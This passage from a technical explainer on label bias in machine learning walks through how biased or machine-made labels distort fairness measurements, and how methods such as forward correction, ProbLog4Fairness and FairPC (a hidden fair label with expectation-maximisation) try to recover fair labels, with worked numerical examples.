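Image segmentation allows a more controlled test. A segmentation program marks which pixels in an image belong to an object, such as a tumour, and researchers can make the reference outlines wrong by a known amount. A common score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, where 100% is a perfect match.

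*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* describes an experiment with 30,000 images of faces. The researchers left the men's outlines alone and shrank the outlines of a chosen share of the women's faces. They then trained a model on these labels and measured how much better it did on men than on women, first against the altered outlines and then against the originals.

| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured on altered outlines | True gap |
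|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |
| 100% | about 2.6 points | 21.0 points |

As the bias grew, the model appeared to become fairer but actually became much less fair. When half the outlines of women's faces were shrunken, the model could not match both those and the intact ones, so it scored badly on women. When all of them were shrunken, it learned to draw women's faces too small, and it scored well because the test outlines were too small as well.

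A successful correction can look like a failure for the same reason. With half the women's outlines shrunk, the researchers trained a model to learn each group's style of outline and then draw everyone in the men's style. Measured against the original outlines, its average IoU rose from 93.1% to 96.7% and the gap between men and women fell from 5.5 points to 0.5. But measured against the altered outlines, the gap rose from 11.5 points to 12.0, so a developer without the originals would probably have abandoned the method.

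The same work tests the audit that compares confident predictions with annotations, without using clean labels. The audit estimated that 3.1% of women's outlines were wrong before any tampering, 9.3% when a quarter had been shrunk and 15.0% when half had been, while its estimate for men stayed at about 3%. It also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small. The signal weakened when every woman's outline was wrong, because the model had learned the error and its predictions no longer differed from the annotations in that way. Repeating the check against clean labels still gave a clear result, with estimated error rates of 18.4% for women and 2.2% for men.

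Shrinking outlines by a fixed amount is a crude imitation of human error. The audit was also harder to interpret on real photographs of skin lesions. Before any tampering, it flagged 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin, a gap that could come from worse annotation or harder images.

### Labels made by machines

Medical datasets increasingly combine a few outlines by experts with many by a program, since experts are expensive. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* used a breast-cancer dataset that has both kinds for each patient. It measured accuracy with Dice, another measure of overlap, where 1 is perfect. The same model's gap between younger and older patients was 0.040 against the experts' outlines and 0.056 against the program's. The automated labels, which the paper calls a "biased ruler", therefore exaggerated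 the gap by 40%. The program itself had been less accurate for younger patients.

Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, found a different distortion in a dataset of 1,255 neck scans. Radiologists checked the outlines for about 40% of the scans, and a model trained on those expert outlines produced the rest. Because no scan has both kinds of outline, Juni and colleagues trained a similar model on expert outlines to produce machine labels for 76 expert-labelled test scans. They then scored the same predictions from another model against both sets of labels.

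| | Expert outlines | Machine outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Average Dice score | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Statistically significant group differences, out of 63 tests | 0 | 11 |
| Spread between the best and worst age groups' medians | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Standard deviation within groups | 0.058 | 0.014 |

All 11 significant results concerned age, yet the age gap was smaller on the machine labels. The model under test and the model that made the labels had learned from some of the same expert outlines, so they made similar mistakes and their outlines matched closely on almost every scan. With so little variation within each age group, a difference of 0.006 between groups was statistically significant, and an auditor who relied only on the significance tests would have reported an age bias.

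Juni and colleagues recommend scoring models against expert labels, reporting the size of a gap as well as its statistical significance, and stating where the test labels came from. They also suggest using a few expert labels to check whether the machine labels are too close to the model to test it. The warning sign is that scores against the machine labels are both much higher and much less varied than scores against the expert labels. Even with expert labels, the absence of a significant racial difference is weak evidence that the model works equally well for Black patients, because only about 20 of the 76 test scans were theirs.

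## How is a classifier trained through a known bias mechanism?

Suppose an audit has settled the flip rates. A developer could train an ordinary classifier on the bank's files and correct its outputs afterwards. The alternative is to put the flip table inside the training. The network produces an estimate p̂ of the true probability that an applicant would repay, and the flip table for the applicant's group converts it into a predicted probability of a positive record:

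q̂ = p̂(1 − f10) + (1 − p̂)f01

Training compares only q̂ with the files. After training, the developer discards the flip table and makes decisions with p̂.

With enough data, training brings q̂ close to the observed probability q. If the flip rates are right and don't add up to one, the true probability p is the only value of p̂ that gives q̂ = q. Training requires the group to choose the right row of the flip table, but the classifier may not need it as an input. Adriaensen and colleagues leave the sensitive attribute out of the classifier's inputs when they assume that the true label doesn't depend on it, and include it otherwise.

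A wrong mechanism is harder to notice when the classifier is trained through it than when the correction is made afterwards. When the officer judged strong applicants correctly and refused half of the creditworthy borderline ones, dividing by 1 − β gave the strong applicants an impossible probability of 1.125, which showed that the mechanism was wrong. A network can't output more than 1, so its output would settle near 1 and the impossible value would never appear. A developer can still find the error by checking whether q̂ matches the recorded approval rate for each kind of applicant. For the strong applicants, q̂ could not exceed 0.80, but the recorded rate is 0.90.

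### One training step

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. For example, suppose the bank refused an applicant from the poorer neighbourhood, the network currently gives that applicant a 0.6 chance of repayment, and β is 0.21.

| | Without the mechanism | With the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a refusal | 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 | 1 − 0.6 × 0.79 = 0.526 |
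| Loss | −ln 0.40 = 0.92 | −ln 0.526 = 0.64 |
| Slope of the loss with respect to p̂ | 1/0.40 = 2.50 | 0.79/0.526 = 1.50 |

A positive slope means that lowering p̂ would reduce the loss. Training therefore lowers p̂ in both cases, but the slope is 40% smaller with the mechanism.

The refusal has less effect on training because it may have been wrong. Of 1,000 applicants like this one, 600 would repay, and prejudiced officers refuse 126 of them. The officers also refuse the 400 who would not repay, so 126 of the 526 refusals, or 24%, are of creditworthy people. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule. The slope with respect to the network's raw score, before its conversion into a probability, is p̂ minus the probability that the true label is positive given the record. The mechanism in effect replaces the recorded 0 with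 0.24, so the slope is 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36, compared with 0.60 − 0 = 0.60 for a network trained as if the refusal were correct.

The mechanism doesn't change the slope of the loss for an approval, because in this model officers never approve anyone who would not repay. At p̂ = 0.6, that slope is −1/0.6, or −1.67. If the true probability is 0.6, the 1,000 applicants have 474 approvals and 526 refusals on file. The total upward pull on p̂ from the approvals is 474 × 1.67 = 790, and the total downward pull from the refusals is 526 × 1.50 = 790, so the estimate stays at 0.6. Without the mechanism, the downward pull is 1,315, and p̂ falls to 0.474.

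How far training discounts a refusal depends on what the network already believes:

| Current estimate p̂ | Probability that a refused applicant is creditworthy |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 |

When an applicant who looks excellent is refused, training attributes the refusal mostly to prejudice. This is correct if prejudice affects all creditworthy applicants in the neighbourhood equally. But if officers refuse applicants who look excellent only for good reasons, training gives too little weight to real evidence about their creditworthiness.

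### Forward correction

Researchers on label noise call this technique forward correction, a name from Patrini, Rozza and colleagues' *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016). Their version multiplies the network's predictions by a single matrix T for the whole dataset, with a row for each true class and a column for each recorded class. Label bias needs one matrix per group. For the poorer neighbourhood, the row for creditworthy applicants is 0.79 approved and 0.21 refused, and the row for applicants who are not creditworthy is 0 approved and 1 refused.

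Patrini and colleagues prove that the classifier with the lowest corrected loss on noisy data also has the lowest ordinary loss on clean data. The proof requires T to be invertible, which for two classes means that the flip rates don't add to one. It also requires a "proper" loss, such as cross-entropy, which is lowest on average when the predicted probability equals the real one. An earlier method added T on top of the network as an extra layer and learned both together, but it needed makeshift rules to work. Patrini and colleagues instead fix T first and then train the classifier.

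The correction was tested on deliberately corrupted labels, once with the true flip rates and once with rates estimated by a version of the anchor method. The table shows accuracy on clean test labels at the heaviest level of lopsided noise. For the film reviews, this meant flipping 40% of the labels in one class and 5% in the other.

| | No added errors | Errors, no correction | Errors, known rates | Errors, estimated rates |
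|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2 classes) | 87% | 58% | 81% | 73% |
| Handwritten digits (10 classes) | 98% | 53% | 97% | 65% |
| Small photographs (10 classes) | 90% | 54% | 88% | 78% |
| Small photographs (100 classes) | 69% | 17% | 68% | 16% |

With the true rates, the correction undid most of the damage, and nearly all of it in the last row. With estimated rates, it ranged from fairly useful to useless. The third column is a best case because the errors in these tests were generated from the same matrix that was given to the method.

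### The mechanism as a program

Adriaensen and colleagues write the bias mechanism as a short program in ProbLog and let software work out the formula for q̂. A ProbLog program consists of facts and rules, and each fact can have a probability. In the rules below, ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and "¬" means "not". The noise rate is 0.10, as in the earlier two-stage example.

| Rule | Meaning |
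|---|---|
| `h(X) :: can_pay_loan(X).` | An applicant with features X can repay, with the probability that the network h computes. |
| `0.21 :: neg_bias(X) :- poor_neighborhood(X).` | Prejudice affects an applicant from the poorer neighbourhood with probability 0.21. |
| `gets_loan(X) :- can_pay_loan(X), ¬neg_bias(X).` | The officer approves people who can repay and whom prejudice doesn't affect. |
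| `0.10 :: noise(X).` | A random recording mistake happens with probability 0.10. |
| `observed_gets_loan(X) :- gets_loan(X), ¬noise(X).` | Without a mistake, an approval goes on file as an approval. |
| `observed_gets_loan(X) :- ¬gets_loan(X), noise(X).` | A mistake puts a refusal on file as an approval. |

ProbLog treats anything it can't derive from the rules as false. The program has no rule for an officer approving someone who can't repay, so in the model this never happens. Leaving out a rule is the same as setting its flip rate to zero, so anyone reviewing the program has to look for missing rules as well as check the written ones.

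ProbLog treats the facts with probabilities as independent coin tosses, and each combination of outcomes is a "possible world". The probability of a recorded approval is the total probability of the worlds in which the rules lead to one. For an applicant from the poorer neighbourhood with p̂ = 0.6, there are eight worlds, and four of them end in a recorded approval:

| Can repay | Prejudice | Mistake | Probability of this world |
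|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 0.6 × 0.79 × 0.9 = 0.4266 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.21 × 0.1 = 0.0126 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.79 × 0.1 = 0.0316 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 × 0.21 × 0.1 = 0.0084 |

The sum is 0.479, which is what the flip table gives (0.6 × 0.732 + 0.4 × 0.10).

Listing worlds soon becomes impractical because each additional fact doubles their number. ProbLog keeps only the rules relevant to the question, turns them into a logical formula, and compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) extended the language so that a neural network can supply the probability of a fact, as in the first rule of the loan program. Each node in the circuit holds a probability and its slope, the rate at which that probability changes with p̂. The circuit passes slopes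 back to the network for training. Without noise, "can repay" has the pair (0.6, 1) and "no prejudice" has (0.79, 0). Multiplying them by the product rule of calculus gives (0.474, 0.79). The slope, 0.79, is the numerator in the training step above, and the rest of the training is standard.

Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of handwritten digits whose only label is their sum. A rule for addition connects the two digits to the sum, so the network learns to read single digits without receiving labels for them. In the loan program, the refusal or approval corresponds to the sum, and creditworthiness corresponds to the hidden digits.

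They also describe a version in which some of the sums are random numbers and training has to learn what share of them is wrong. This resembles the unidentifiable problem of learning β from biased records, except that the images can show that a label is wrong. A clear picture of a 3 and a clear picture of a 5 can only add up to 8, so a recorded 11 must be an error. A loan applicant's file doesn't establish with the same certainty whether the applicant will repay.

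For a single sensitive group and a yes-or-no label, the compiled program is the formula for q̂, which a developer could type in by hand. In this case, the method is forward correction with a separate matrix for each group. A program becomes more useful as the mechanism gets larger. Adriaensen and colleagues also argue that practitioners find causal graphs hard to work with and that rules are easier to read and revise. That is plausible, but their experiments test only accuracy and fairness.

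### Several mechanisms in a row

The loan program already chains two mechanisms, since it applies noise to the label that the prejudice produces. A developer can add further stages, each taking the previous stage's label as its input. If prejudice against a neighbourhood causes 20% of its creditworthy applicants to be rejected, and prejudice against older people then causes 10% of the remaining older applicants to be rejected, a creditworthy older applicant from that neighbourhood is approved with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The combined bias rate is 0.28, slightly below the two rates' sum of 0.30.

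This multiplication assumes that the two prejudices act independently and that each rate measures the effect of one stage alone. Suppose annotators wrongly turn 20% of all positive labels negative, regardless of who is in the picture. An analyst who measured the error rate separately for three attributes would find 20% each time. Combining the three rates would then give 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, even though the true rate is 20%.

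### Invented applicants

Adriaensen and colleagues first tested their method, ProbLog4Fairness, on synthetic datasets of 10,000 people, half of them in the sensitive group. Each person has four yes-or-no features, one for a resource such as income and three for things related to it, such as education. The true label is positive if the number of favourable features plus a random amount exceeds a threshold. The researchers then changed positive labels in the sensitive group to negative at a chosen bias rate and added 10% random noise.

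They compared the method with five others and scored all of them on the true labels:

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Lower baseline | Train on the biased labels as they are. |
| Upper baseline | Train on the true labels. |
| Unawareness | Train on the biased labels without telling the classifier who is in the sensitive group. |
| Massaging | Change some labels in both groups before training, to even out the positive rates. |
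| Error parity | Train on the biased labels, then adjust the predictions to satisfy statistical parity. |

They measured fairness by statistical disparity, the average predicted probability for the sensitive group minus the average for everyone else. As they raised the bias rate from 0 to 1, ProbLog4Fairness with the correct rates stayed close to the upper baseline in both accuracy and disparity. Unawareness, massaging and error parity mostly closed the gap between the groups but predicted the true labels less accurately. The results were similar for measurement bias and historical bias. For both, they used a program that corrects the features, running it during training for measurement bias and only at prediction time for historical bias.

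Unawareness can be fair but inaccurate. A classifier that can't distinguish the groups learns the average of their labels, so with half the people in the sensitive group it learns p(1 − β/2). At a bias rate of 0.6, everyone needs a true probability of 0.71 to get a positive prediction. The classifier treats the two groups equally, but it denies some members of both the positive predictions they deserve.

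Several features of this test favour the method. The program has the same structure as the process that generated the data, and its rates come from the same equations. Four yes-or-no features allow only 16 combinations, so the training data include hundreds of people with each combination, and the network can learn their observed rates almost exactly. One function also fits both groups, so the classifier can learn from the other group's labels what the sensitive group's labels no longer show. The experiment confirms that the mathematics and the software work when the assumptions hold, but other data are needed to find out how often they hold.

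### Removing only part of a gap

In a second set of synthetic data, the groups' true base rates differed because people outside the sensitive group got an extra point towards the threshold. The published settings imply true base rates of about 64% for them and 47% for the sensitive group. Label bias then widened the gap in the recorded labels.

ProbLog4Fairness with the correct β reproduced the disparity of the classifier trained on true labels and removed only what the bias had added. According to Adriaensen and colleagues, the fairness baselines couldn't separate the two sources of disparity and pushed it to zero. This may be the method's biggest advantage over a parity constraint. But the method relies entirely on β, which the researchers supplied, to determine which part of the gap is unfair, so a wrong β would remove the wrong amount. Adriaensen and colleagues call the remaining 17-point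 difference "nonproblematic", which is a judgement about where it came from. If past discrimination had caused that difference, the label-bias program would preserve it.

The researchers then fixed the true bias rate at 0.3 and trained with assumed rates from 0 to 1. Accuracy was highest at the true rate and changed little at nearby rates, so they conclude that an estimate from a modest audited sample would be good enough.

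The coarse features probably explain some of this tolerance. In the sensitive group, the true probability depends only on how many of the four features are favourable, so it takes just five values, about 0.11, 0.23, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.77. An incorrect β moves the effective cut-off, but nobody has a probability between 0.40 and 0.60. The cut-off formula implies that any assumed β from about 0.16 to 0.44 would give every person the same classification as the correct value. Real applicants have a much smoother range of probabilities, and some would be near the cut-off wherever it lay.

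The average prediction is more sensitive to the assumed β. The group's true average is 47%, but an ideally trained network would predict an average of 41% with an assumed β of 0.2 and 55% with an assumed β of 0.4.

### Students and their exams

To test on human bias, Adriaensen and colleagues used the 856 students with recorded exam results. The biased labels came from annotators primed against boys. They trained classifiers on these labels and scored the classifiers on the exam results. Because most students passed, they reported F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted passes that are correct) with recall (the share of real passes that the classifier finds) and is high only if both are high.

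ProbLog4Fairness had a higher F1 than unawareness, massaging and error parity, and its disparity came close to the real difference between girls and boys. It still scored below the classifier trained on exam results. The researchers attribute the shortfall to other biases that the program left out. This fits the labels, because annotators also marked down heavy drinkers and students who studied little.

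The F1 scores in the published graph lie roughly between 0.80 and 0.90. A rule that predicted that every student would pass would have a precision of 83% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.90, and would show no disparity. The ranking of the methods is therefore evidence that the correction undid some of the damage from the biased labels, but only weak evidence that the corrected classifier can tell which students will fail.

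Two simpler programs got a higher F1 than the full one. One assumed that annotators never passed a student who had failed, and the other assumed that they made no errors about girls. Both assumptions are false for these data, because annotators passed 24 students who had failed and failed 54 girls who had passed. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest that the full program may have done worse because its rates were poorly estimated, or because a flexible mechanism leaves the classifier too little to learn from.

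The choice of measure offers another explanation. Applying the cut-off formula to each program's flip rates gives the observed probability at which it would start to predict a pass:

| Program | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Full flip table | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| No undeserved passes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| No errors about girls | 0.50 | 0.39 |

These figures are only a guide, because the classifier in the experiment was not given the students' gender. But both simplifications lower the threshold for predicting a pass for at least one group and raise it for neither, so they should produce more predicted passes, and on these data a classifier that passes nearly everyone gets a high F1 score. The result is therefore a poor reason to prefer simple mechanisms in general.

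For the students, the researchers used focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to cases the network already gets right. Focal loss isn't a proper loss, so the guarantee by Patrini and colleagues doesn't strictly cover this experiment.

### Faces

The last experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people label the attributes independently and found at least 95% agreement on only 12 of the 40. For "mouth slightly open", they estimated that about 20% of the "true" labels and 2% of the "false" ones were wrong.

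Those percentages are shares of recorded labels, so they can't go directly into a flip table. If 500 of 1,000 photographs are labelled "true", then 100 of these really show closed mouths, and 10 of the 500 labelled "false" really show open ones. Annotators would therefore have recorded 17% of the 590 closed mouths as open and 2% of the 410 open mouths as closed. The error is again lopsided, but here it adds positives instead of removing them.

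Adriaensen and colleagues treated three other attributes, smiling, blurry and high cheekbones, as the sensitive groups because they correlate with the labelling errors. One version of the program corrected for a single attribute, and another chained all three, with four flip rates at each stage. They trained a standard 50-layer image network and scored it on the cleaned labels. The F1 scores are approximate readings from their published graph.

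| Training | F1 on cleaned labels |
|---|---|
| Original labels, no correction | 0.86 |
| Corrected for blurry | 0.88 |
| Corrected for high cheekbones | 0.89 |
| Corrected for smiling | 0.90 |
| Corrected for all three | 0.92 |
| Cleaned labels | 0.95 |

The reported gain from cleaned labels is 10.18%, which must be a relative increase, since the difference is about 9 points. The chained program recovered roughly two thirds of that gain. Correcting for all three attributes also brought the disparities closer to their true values than correcting for one did, so fixing the bias for one attribute can leave bias related to the others uncorrected.

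This is encouraging, because photographs are far more complex than four yes-or-no features and the errors are real. The causal explanation is less convincing, because Wu and colleagues found that agreement on high cheekbones was essentially random, and high cheekbones don't cause an annotator to misjudge a mouth. The attribute may help because it overlaps with smiling, which changes the shape of both the cheeks and the mouth. If so, the three stages let the flip rates vary with what is in the picture, and the program is a useful approximation that doesn't describe how the labels went wrong.

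### Right rates, wrong results

In all these experiments, the flip rates were either known exactly or estimated from clean labels. Feng and colleagues found that accurate rates were not enough for forward correction on standard image collections. Even when they used the exact matrix of flip rates, accuracy on clean test images rose to a peak and then, as training continued, fell to the level of a network without any correction.

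As the worked training step shows, the mechanism weakens the effect of a refusal, but the slope is positive at every value of p̂, so a refusal always lowers the estimate. The method recovers the truth only because the approvals of similar applicants raise the estimate again. A large network can memorise its training data and fit each applicant separately. Each estimate then depends on a single label, so it drifts to 0 for every refused applicant and to 1 for every approved one, and the network reproduces the biased records.

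Stopping training in time helps. Adriaensen and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest loss on held-out data, and their synthetic data were too simple to memorise in this way. Feng and colleagues got better results by starting from a pretrained network and blending pairs of training images. On a ten-class image collection with half the labels noisy, this raised accuracy from 79.8% with plain forward correction to 88.8%. Blending alone reached 87.1%, so the correction may have contributed little at that noise level. Collecting up to ten labels per image also helped, because the labels for one image can then balance each other. A bank usually has only one decision per applicant, so it could not balance labels in this way.

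The correction can also fail when the errors don't follow the table. In *Noisy Ostracods*, a 2024 dataset for identifying tiny crustaceans, the researchers checked the labels by hand and gave a matrix method the true flip rates. It still performed poorly, which they take as a sign that the errors depended on more than the true class. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods that estimate the matrix did much worse when the chance of an error depended on the individual image than when it was the same for all images. The student labels have the same problem, though neither test concerns bias against a group of people.

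### Another use for clean labels

Methods of this kind need true labels or a known bias, as *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* points out, but label bias mostly arises where true labels are expensive or impossible to get. The comparisons by Adriaensen and colleagues are somewhat uneven because, on the student and face datasets, ProbLog4Fairness used flip rates estimated from clean labels, while the competing fairness methods were not given this information. A developer who has some clean labels could also train on them directly.

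Patrini and colleagues provide figures for that choice from Clothing1M, a collection of a million photographs of clothes with unreliable labels, plus 50,000 with clean ones. They estimated the matrix by comparing clean and noisy labels for the same pictures, and trained the same type of network in four ways.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 million noisy labels, no correction | 68.9% |
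| 1 million noisy labels, forward correction | 69.8% |
| 50,000 clean labels only | 75.2% |
| Forward correction on the noisy labels, then further training on the clean ones | 80.4% |

Forward correction alone added less than one point, and the clean labels alone did much better. Combining the two worked best, but the comparison didn't include a model trained without correction and then trained further on the clean labels, so it isn't clear how much of the final result is due to the correction.

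A developer with 50,000 clean labels could train a classifier on them directly instead of only using them to estimate flip rates. If a bank has audited only 370 applicants, those labels may be enough to estimate one flip rate but are probably too few to train a good classifier. The bank can still use them both to set the rates and in training, where the developer can compare p̂ directly with the true label for each audited applicant and apply the flip table only to predictions for the others.

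## How is a hidden fair label inferred when the flip rates are unknown?

Without an audit, a developer can try to estimate the true labels and the flip rates together from the records. The model treats the true label, which researchers using this approach usually call the "fair label", as a latent variable, meaning one that affects the data but never appears in them. Many combinations of base rate and flip rates fit the same records, so the method needs an extra assumption, usually that fair labels are equally common in every group.

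### Naive Bayes with a hidden label

*Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (Calders and Verwer, 2010) added a hidden fair label to naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers. Naive Bayes starts from the overall share of positives and adjusts it for each feature, treating the features as unrelated within each class. Suppose half of all applicants would repay, and a high salary is twice as common among those who would as among those who wouldn't. An applicant with a high salary then has odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance of repaying. If the file also lists a tax bracket, which is determined by the salary, naive Bayes doubles the odds again to 4 to 1, or 80%, even though the bracket adds no new information.

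In the Adult census dataset, about 30% of the men and 11% of the women have a high income, according to *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012). Ordinary naive Bayes widened this 19-point gap to 34 points in its predictions, and the gap was still 28 points when gender was not an input. Calders and Verwer tried three remedies: adjusting the probability of a positive decision, training a separate model for each group and balancing the two, and adding the hidden label. Kamishima and colleagues report that the two-model version did best. But Adult has only one set of labels, so that comparison couldn't show which method recovers fair labels.

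The naive assumption does more harm when the class is hidden. In ordinary naive Bayes, the labels at least define the two classes. With a hidden label, training searches for a two-way split of the population that accounts for the correlations between features. Salary and tax bracket are strongly correlated, so the split may separate rich from poor instead of creditworthy from not.

It can also make a fairness guarantee worthless. Choi and colleagues give an example with a single yes-or-no feature:

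| | Share of group with the feature | Score with it | Score without it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Group 2 | 40% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

Under the wrong assumption that half of each group has the feature, the average score would come out as 0.55 for both groups, and the classifier would appear fair. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017) call this kind of mismatch "model bias" in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*. They also point out that real decisions use a cut-off, not an average score. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier in the table would accept 70% of one group and 40% of the other, so a 13-point gap in scores becomes a 30-point gap in decisions.

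### What each assumption does

Choi and colleagues kept the hidden label and dropped the naive assumption. Their method, FairPC, describes each person with four variables and multiplies four probabilities:

P(A, Y, X, Ỹ) = P(A) × P(Y) × P(X | Y, A) × P(Ỹ | Y, A)

The second factor is P(Y) and not P(Y | A), so the fair label is independent of the group. This gives the predictions statistical parity on average, as long as the model describes the data accurately. Any gap between the groups' recorded labels must then come from the flip table.

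The last factor is the flip table, P(Ỹ | Y, A), and all four of its rates are unknown. It lets the recorded labels differ between groups even though the fair labels don't. A simpler model would have no hidden label and would treat the recorded label as independent of the group. Choi and colleagues show that the simpler model can never fit the data better than theirs, because it is the special case of their model where the fair label always equals the recorded one. When the recorded rates differ between groups, the simpler model fits worse.

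The features do not appear in the flip table, which corresponds to the missing arrow from X to Ỹ. The method depends entirely on this assumption. If features, group and record could all influence one another directly, the model could fit any dataset perfectly with a random "fair label" unrelated to the other variables. Without the arrow, the fair label is the only link between features and record within a group, so the model has to use it to account for patterns such as well-paid applicants being approved more often.

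The features may depend on the group as well as the fair label. If most creditworthy people in the richer neighbourhood own their homes but few creditworthy people in the poorer one do, renting will count less against an applicant from the poorer neighbourhood.

### Sums and products

P(X | Y, A) is the hard part because it has to cover every combination of perhaps 20 features. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary causal graph can take impractically long, and many deep generative models can't calculate them at all. Choi and colleagues use a probabilistic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications like the one that ProbLog compiles. Each input node gives the probability of one variable's value. A product node multiplies the probabilities of independent parts, and a sum node takes a weighted average over different kinds of people.

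The top of FairPC's circuit is a sum with four branches, one for each combination of group and fair label. Within a branch, a product node multiplies the probability of the recorded label by the probability of the features, so the two are independent once the group and fair label are known. The branch weights give both groups the same rate of positive fair labels. If 30% of people are in the minority and half of all fair labels are positive, the weights must be 0.15 for each minority branch and 0.35 for each majority branch.

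Suppose the circuit gives a new minority applicant's features a probability of 0.02 among the minority's fair positives and 0.01 among its fair negatives. Multiplying each by its branch's weight of 0.15 gives 0.0030 and 0.0015, so the chance of a positive fair label is 0.0030/0.0045, or 67%. The applicant has no recorded label yet, so the circuit sets that input to 1, and it treats any missing feature the same way. The calculation is exact and takes a single pass through the circuit.

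Software chooses the lower part of the circuit from the data. It starts with a tree of links between features and repeatedly splits off cases where features depend strongly on each other. The circuit can therefore represent the dependence between salary and tax bracket, which naive Bayes leaves out.

### Guess, refit, repeat

FairPC uses expectation-maximisation (EM) to estimate the fair labels and the flip rates together. EM alternates between guessing and refitting, and the Dawid–Skene method uses it too. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) says that EM can be expected to give accurate results if the first guess is not far from the truth.

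The synthetic data made by Choi and colleagues show how the guessing step works. Half of each group has a positive fair label. In the minority, 80% of the fair positives and 10% of the fair negatives get a positive record. In the majority, the figures are 90% and 40%. For 1,000 people in each group:

| | Positive record | Of these, fair positives | Negative record | Of these, fair positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
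| Minority | 450 | 400 (89%) | 550 | 100 (18%) |
| Majority | 650 | 450 (69%) | 350 | 50 (14%) |

A minority member with a negative record has an 18% chance of deserving a positive one, and almost a third of the majority's positive records are undeserved. These figures then change with each person's features. If the minority member's features are four times as common among people who deserve a positive record as among those who deserve a negative one, the 18% rises to 47%.

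EM doesn't know the true rates, so it has to start from a guess. Suppose it assumes a base rate of 50% and that 10% of labels are wrong everywhere. Leaving features aside, each person with a positive record then counts as 0.9 of a fair positive, and each person with a negative record as 0.1. The minority gets 450 × 0.9 + 550 × 0.1 = 460 fair positives, of whom 405 have a positive record, so the new estimate is 405/460 = 0.88. Doing the same for the other three rates gives:

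| Chance of a positive record | Starting guess | After one round | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, fair positives | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Minority, fair negatives | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Majority, fair positives | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Majority, fair negatives | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The starting guess treated the groups identically, but after one round the table already shows fair positives less likely to receive a positive label in the minority, and fair negatives more likely to receive one in the majority. Each round also re-estimates the base rate from both groups together. EM repeats this until the estimates stop changing noticeably. No round can make the fit to the records worse, though the process may stop at estimates that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall. FairPC completes each round in one pass up the circuit and one pass down, without writing out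 the guessed labels.

### Trading places

As with annotators' votes, swapping the two values of the hidden label, along with the rows of the flip table, leaves the fit unchanged but reverses every prediction.

In several of the runs that Choi and colleagues started from random values, the fair labels were swapped for the majority only. The estimated chance of a positive record was near 0.4 for the majority's fair positives, where the true value was 0.9, and near 1.0 for its fair negatives, where the true value was 0.4. Such a model gives sensible predictions for the minority and backward ones for the majority, but it still satisfies statistical parity. Their choice of base rate makes this easy, because when half of the labels are positive, swapping them leaves the base rate unchanged. If the base rate were 30%, swapping the labels in one group would change that group's rate to 70%, and the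 two groups' rates would no longer be equal.

A poor start cannot be detected from the quality of the fit. On a test set with ten features, the average log-probability that the model gave to each person's data was −7.024 with random starts and −7.022 with the start that Choi and colleagues recommend.

They recommend starting from a flip table in which the recorded label always equals the fair one. This is correct if the records are already fair, and if they aren't, the fair labels should still stay as close to them as fairness allows. From this start, the estimates ended up very close to the true flip rates. In practice, the starting flip rates have to be slightly above zero, because EM can't raise a probability that starts at exactly zero.

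### How much do the data decide?

Favier and colleagues studied the same combination of assumptions, equal base rates plus a flip table that ignores the features, and worked out which base rates a dataset allows. The earlier limit on flip rates, which comes from the highest observed probability, also limits each group's base rate:

base rate ≤ (average observed probability) / (highest observed probability)

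The same argument applied to negative labels gives a lower limit, and the shared base rate has to lie within both groups' limits.

Sometimes no shared base rate is consistent with the records. In the invented dataset of graduates described earlier, the men's base rate must be 71%, while the women's lies between 27% and 41%. Label bias can't have produced those records from equal base rates, so a developer who ran this check would know not to use FairPC on them.

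In a second invented dataset, any shared base rate from one third to two thirds is possible, each with its own flip rates. The assumptions pass the check here but don't determine which base rate is right. In FairPC, that could depend on the starting point, which favours solutions close to the records, or on any restriction the circuit places on how features relate to each other. Features that are independent given the fair label work like labels from independent annotators, and three of them can be enough to determine the error rates. The naive assumption therefore makes the hidden label easier to infer, though the result may be wrong. The more flexible the circuit, the more the result depends on where EM started.

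### Tests with and without fair labels

Choi and colleagues generated synthetic datasets with 10 to 30 features and scored the methods against the fair labels. FairPC's accuracy was on average about 0.17 higher than FairLR's, a logistic regression trained on the recorded labels with a fairness constraint, and its predictions were about as even between groups. These data left a lot of room for improvement because, by the cut-off formula for uncorrected classifiers, a classifier that reproduced the recorded labels would accept majority members with at least a 20% chance of a positive fair label but require at least a 57% chance for minority members.

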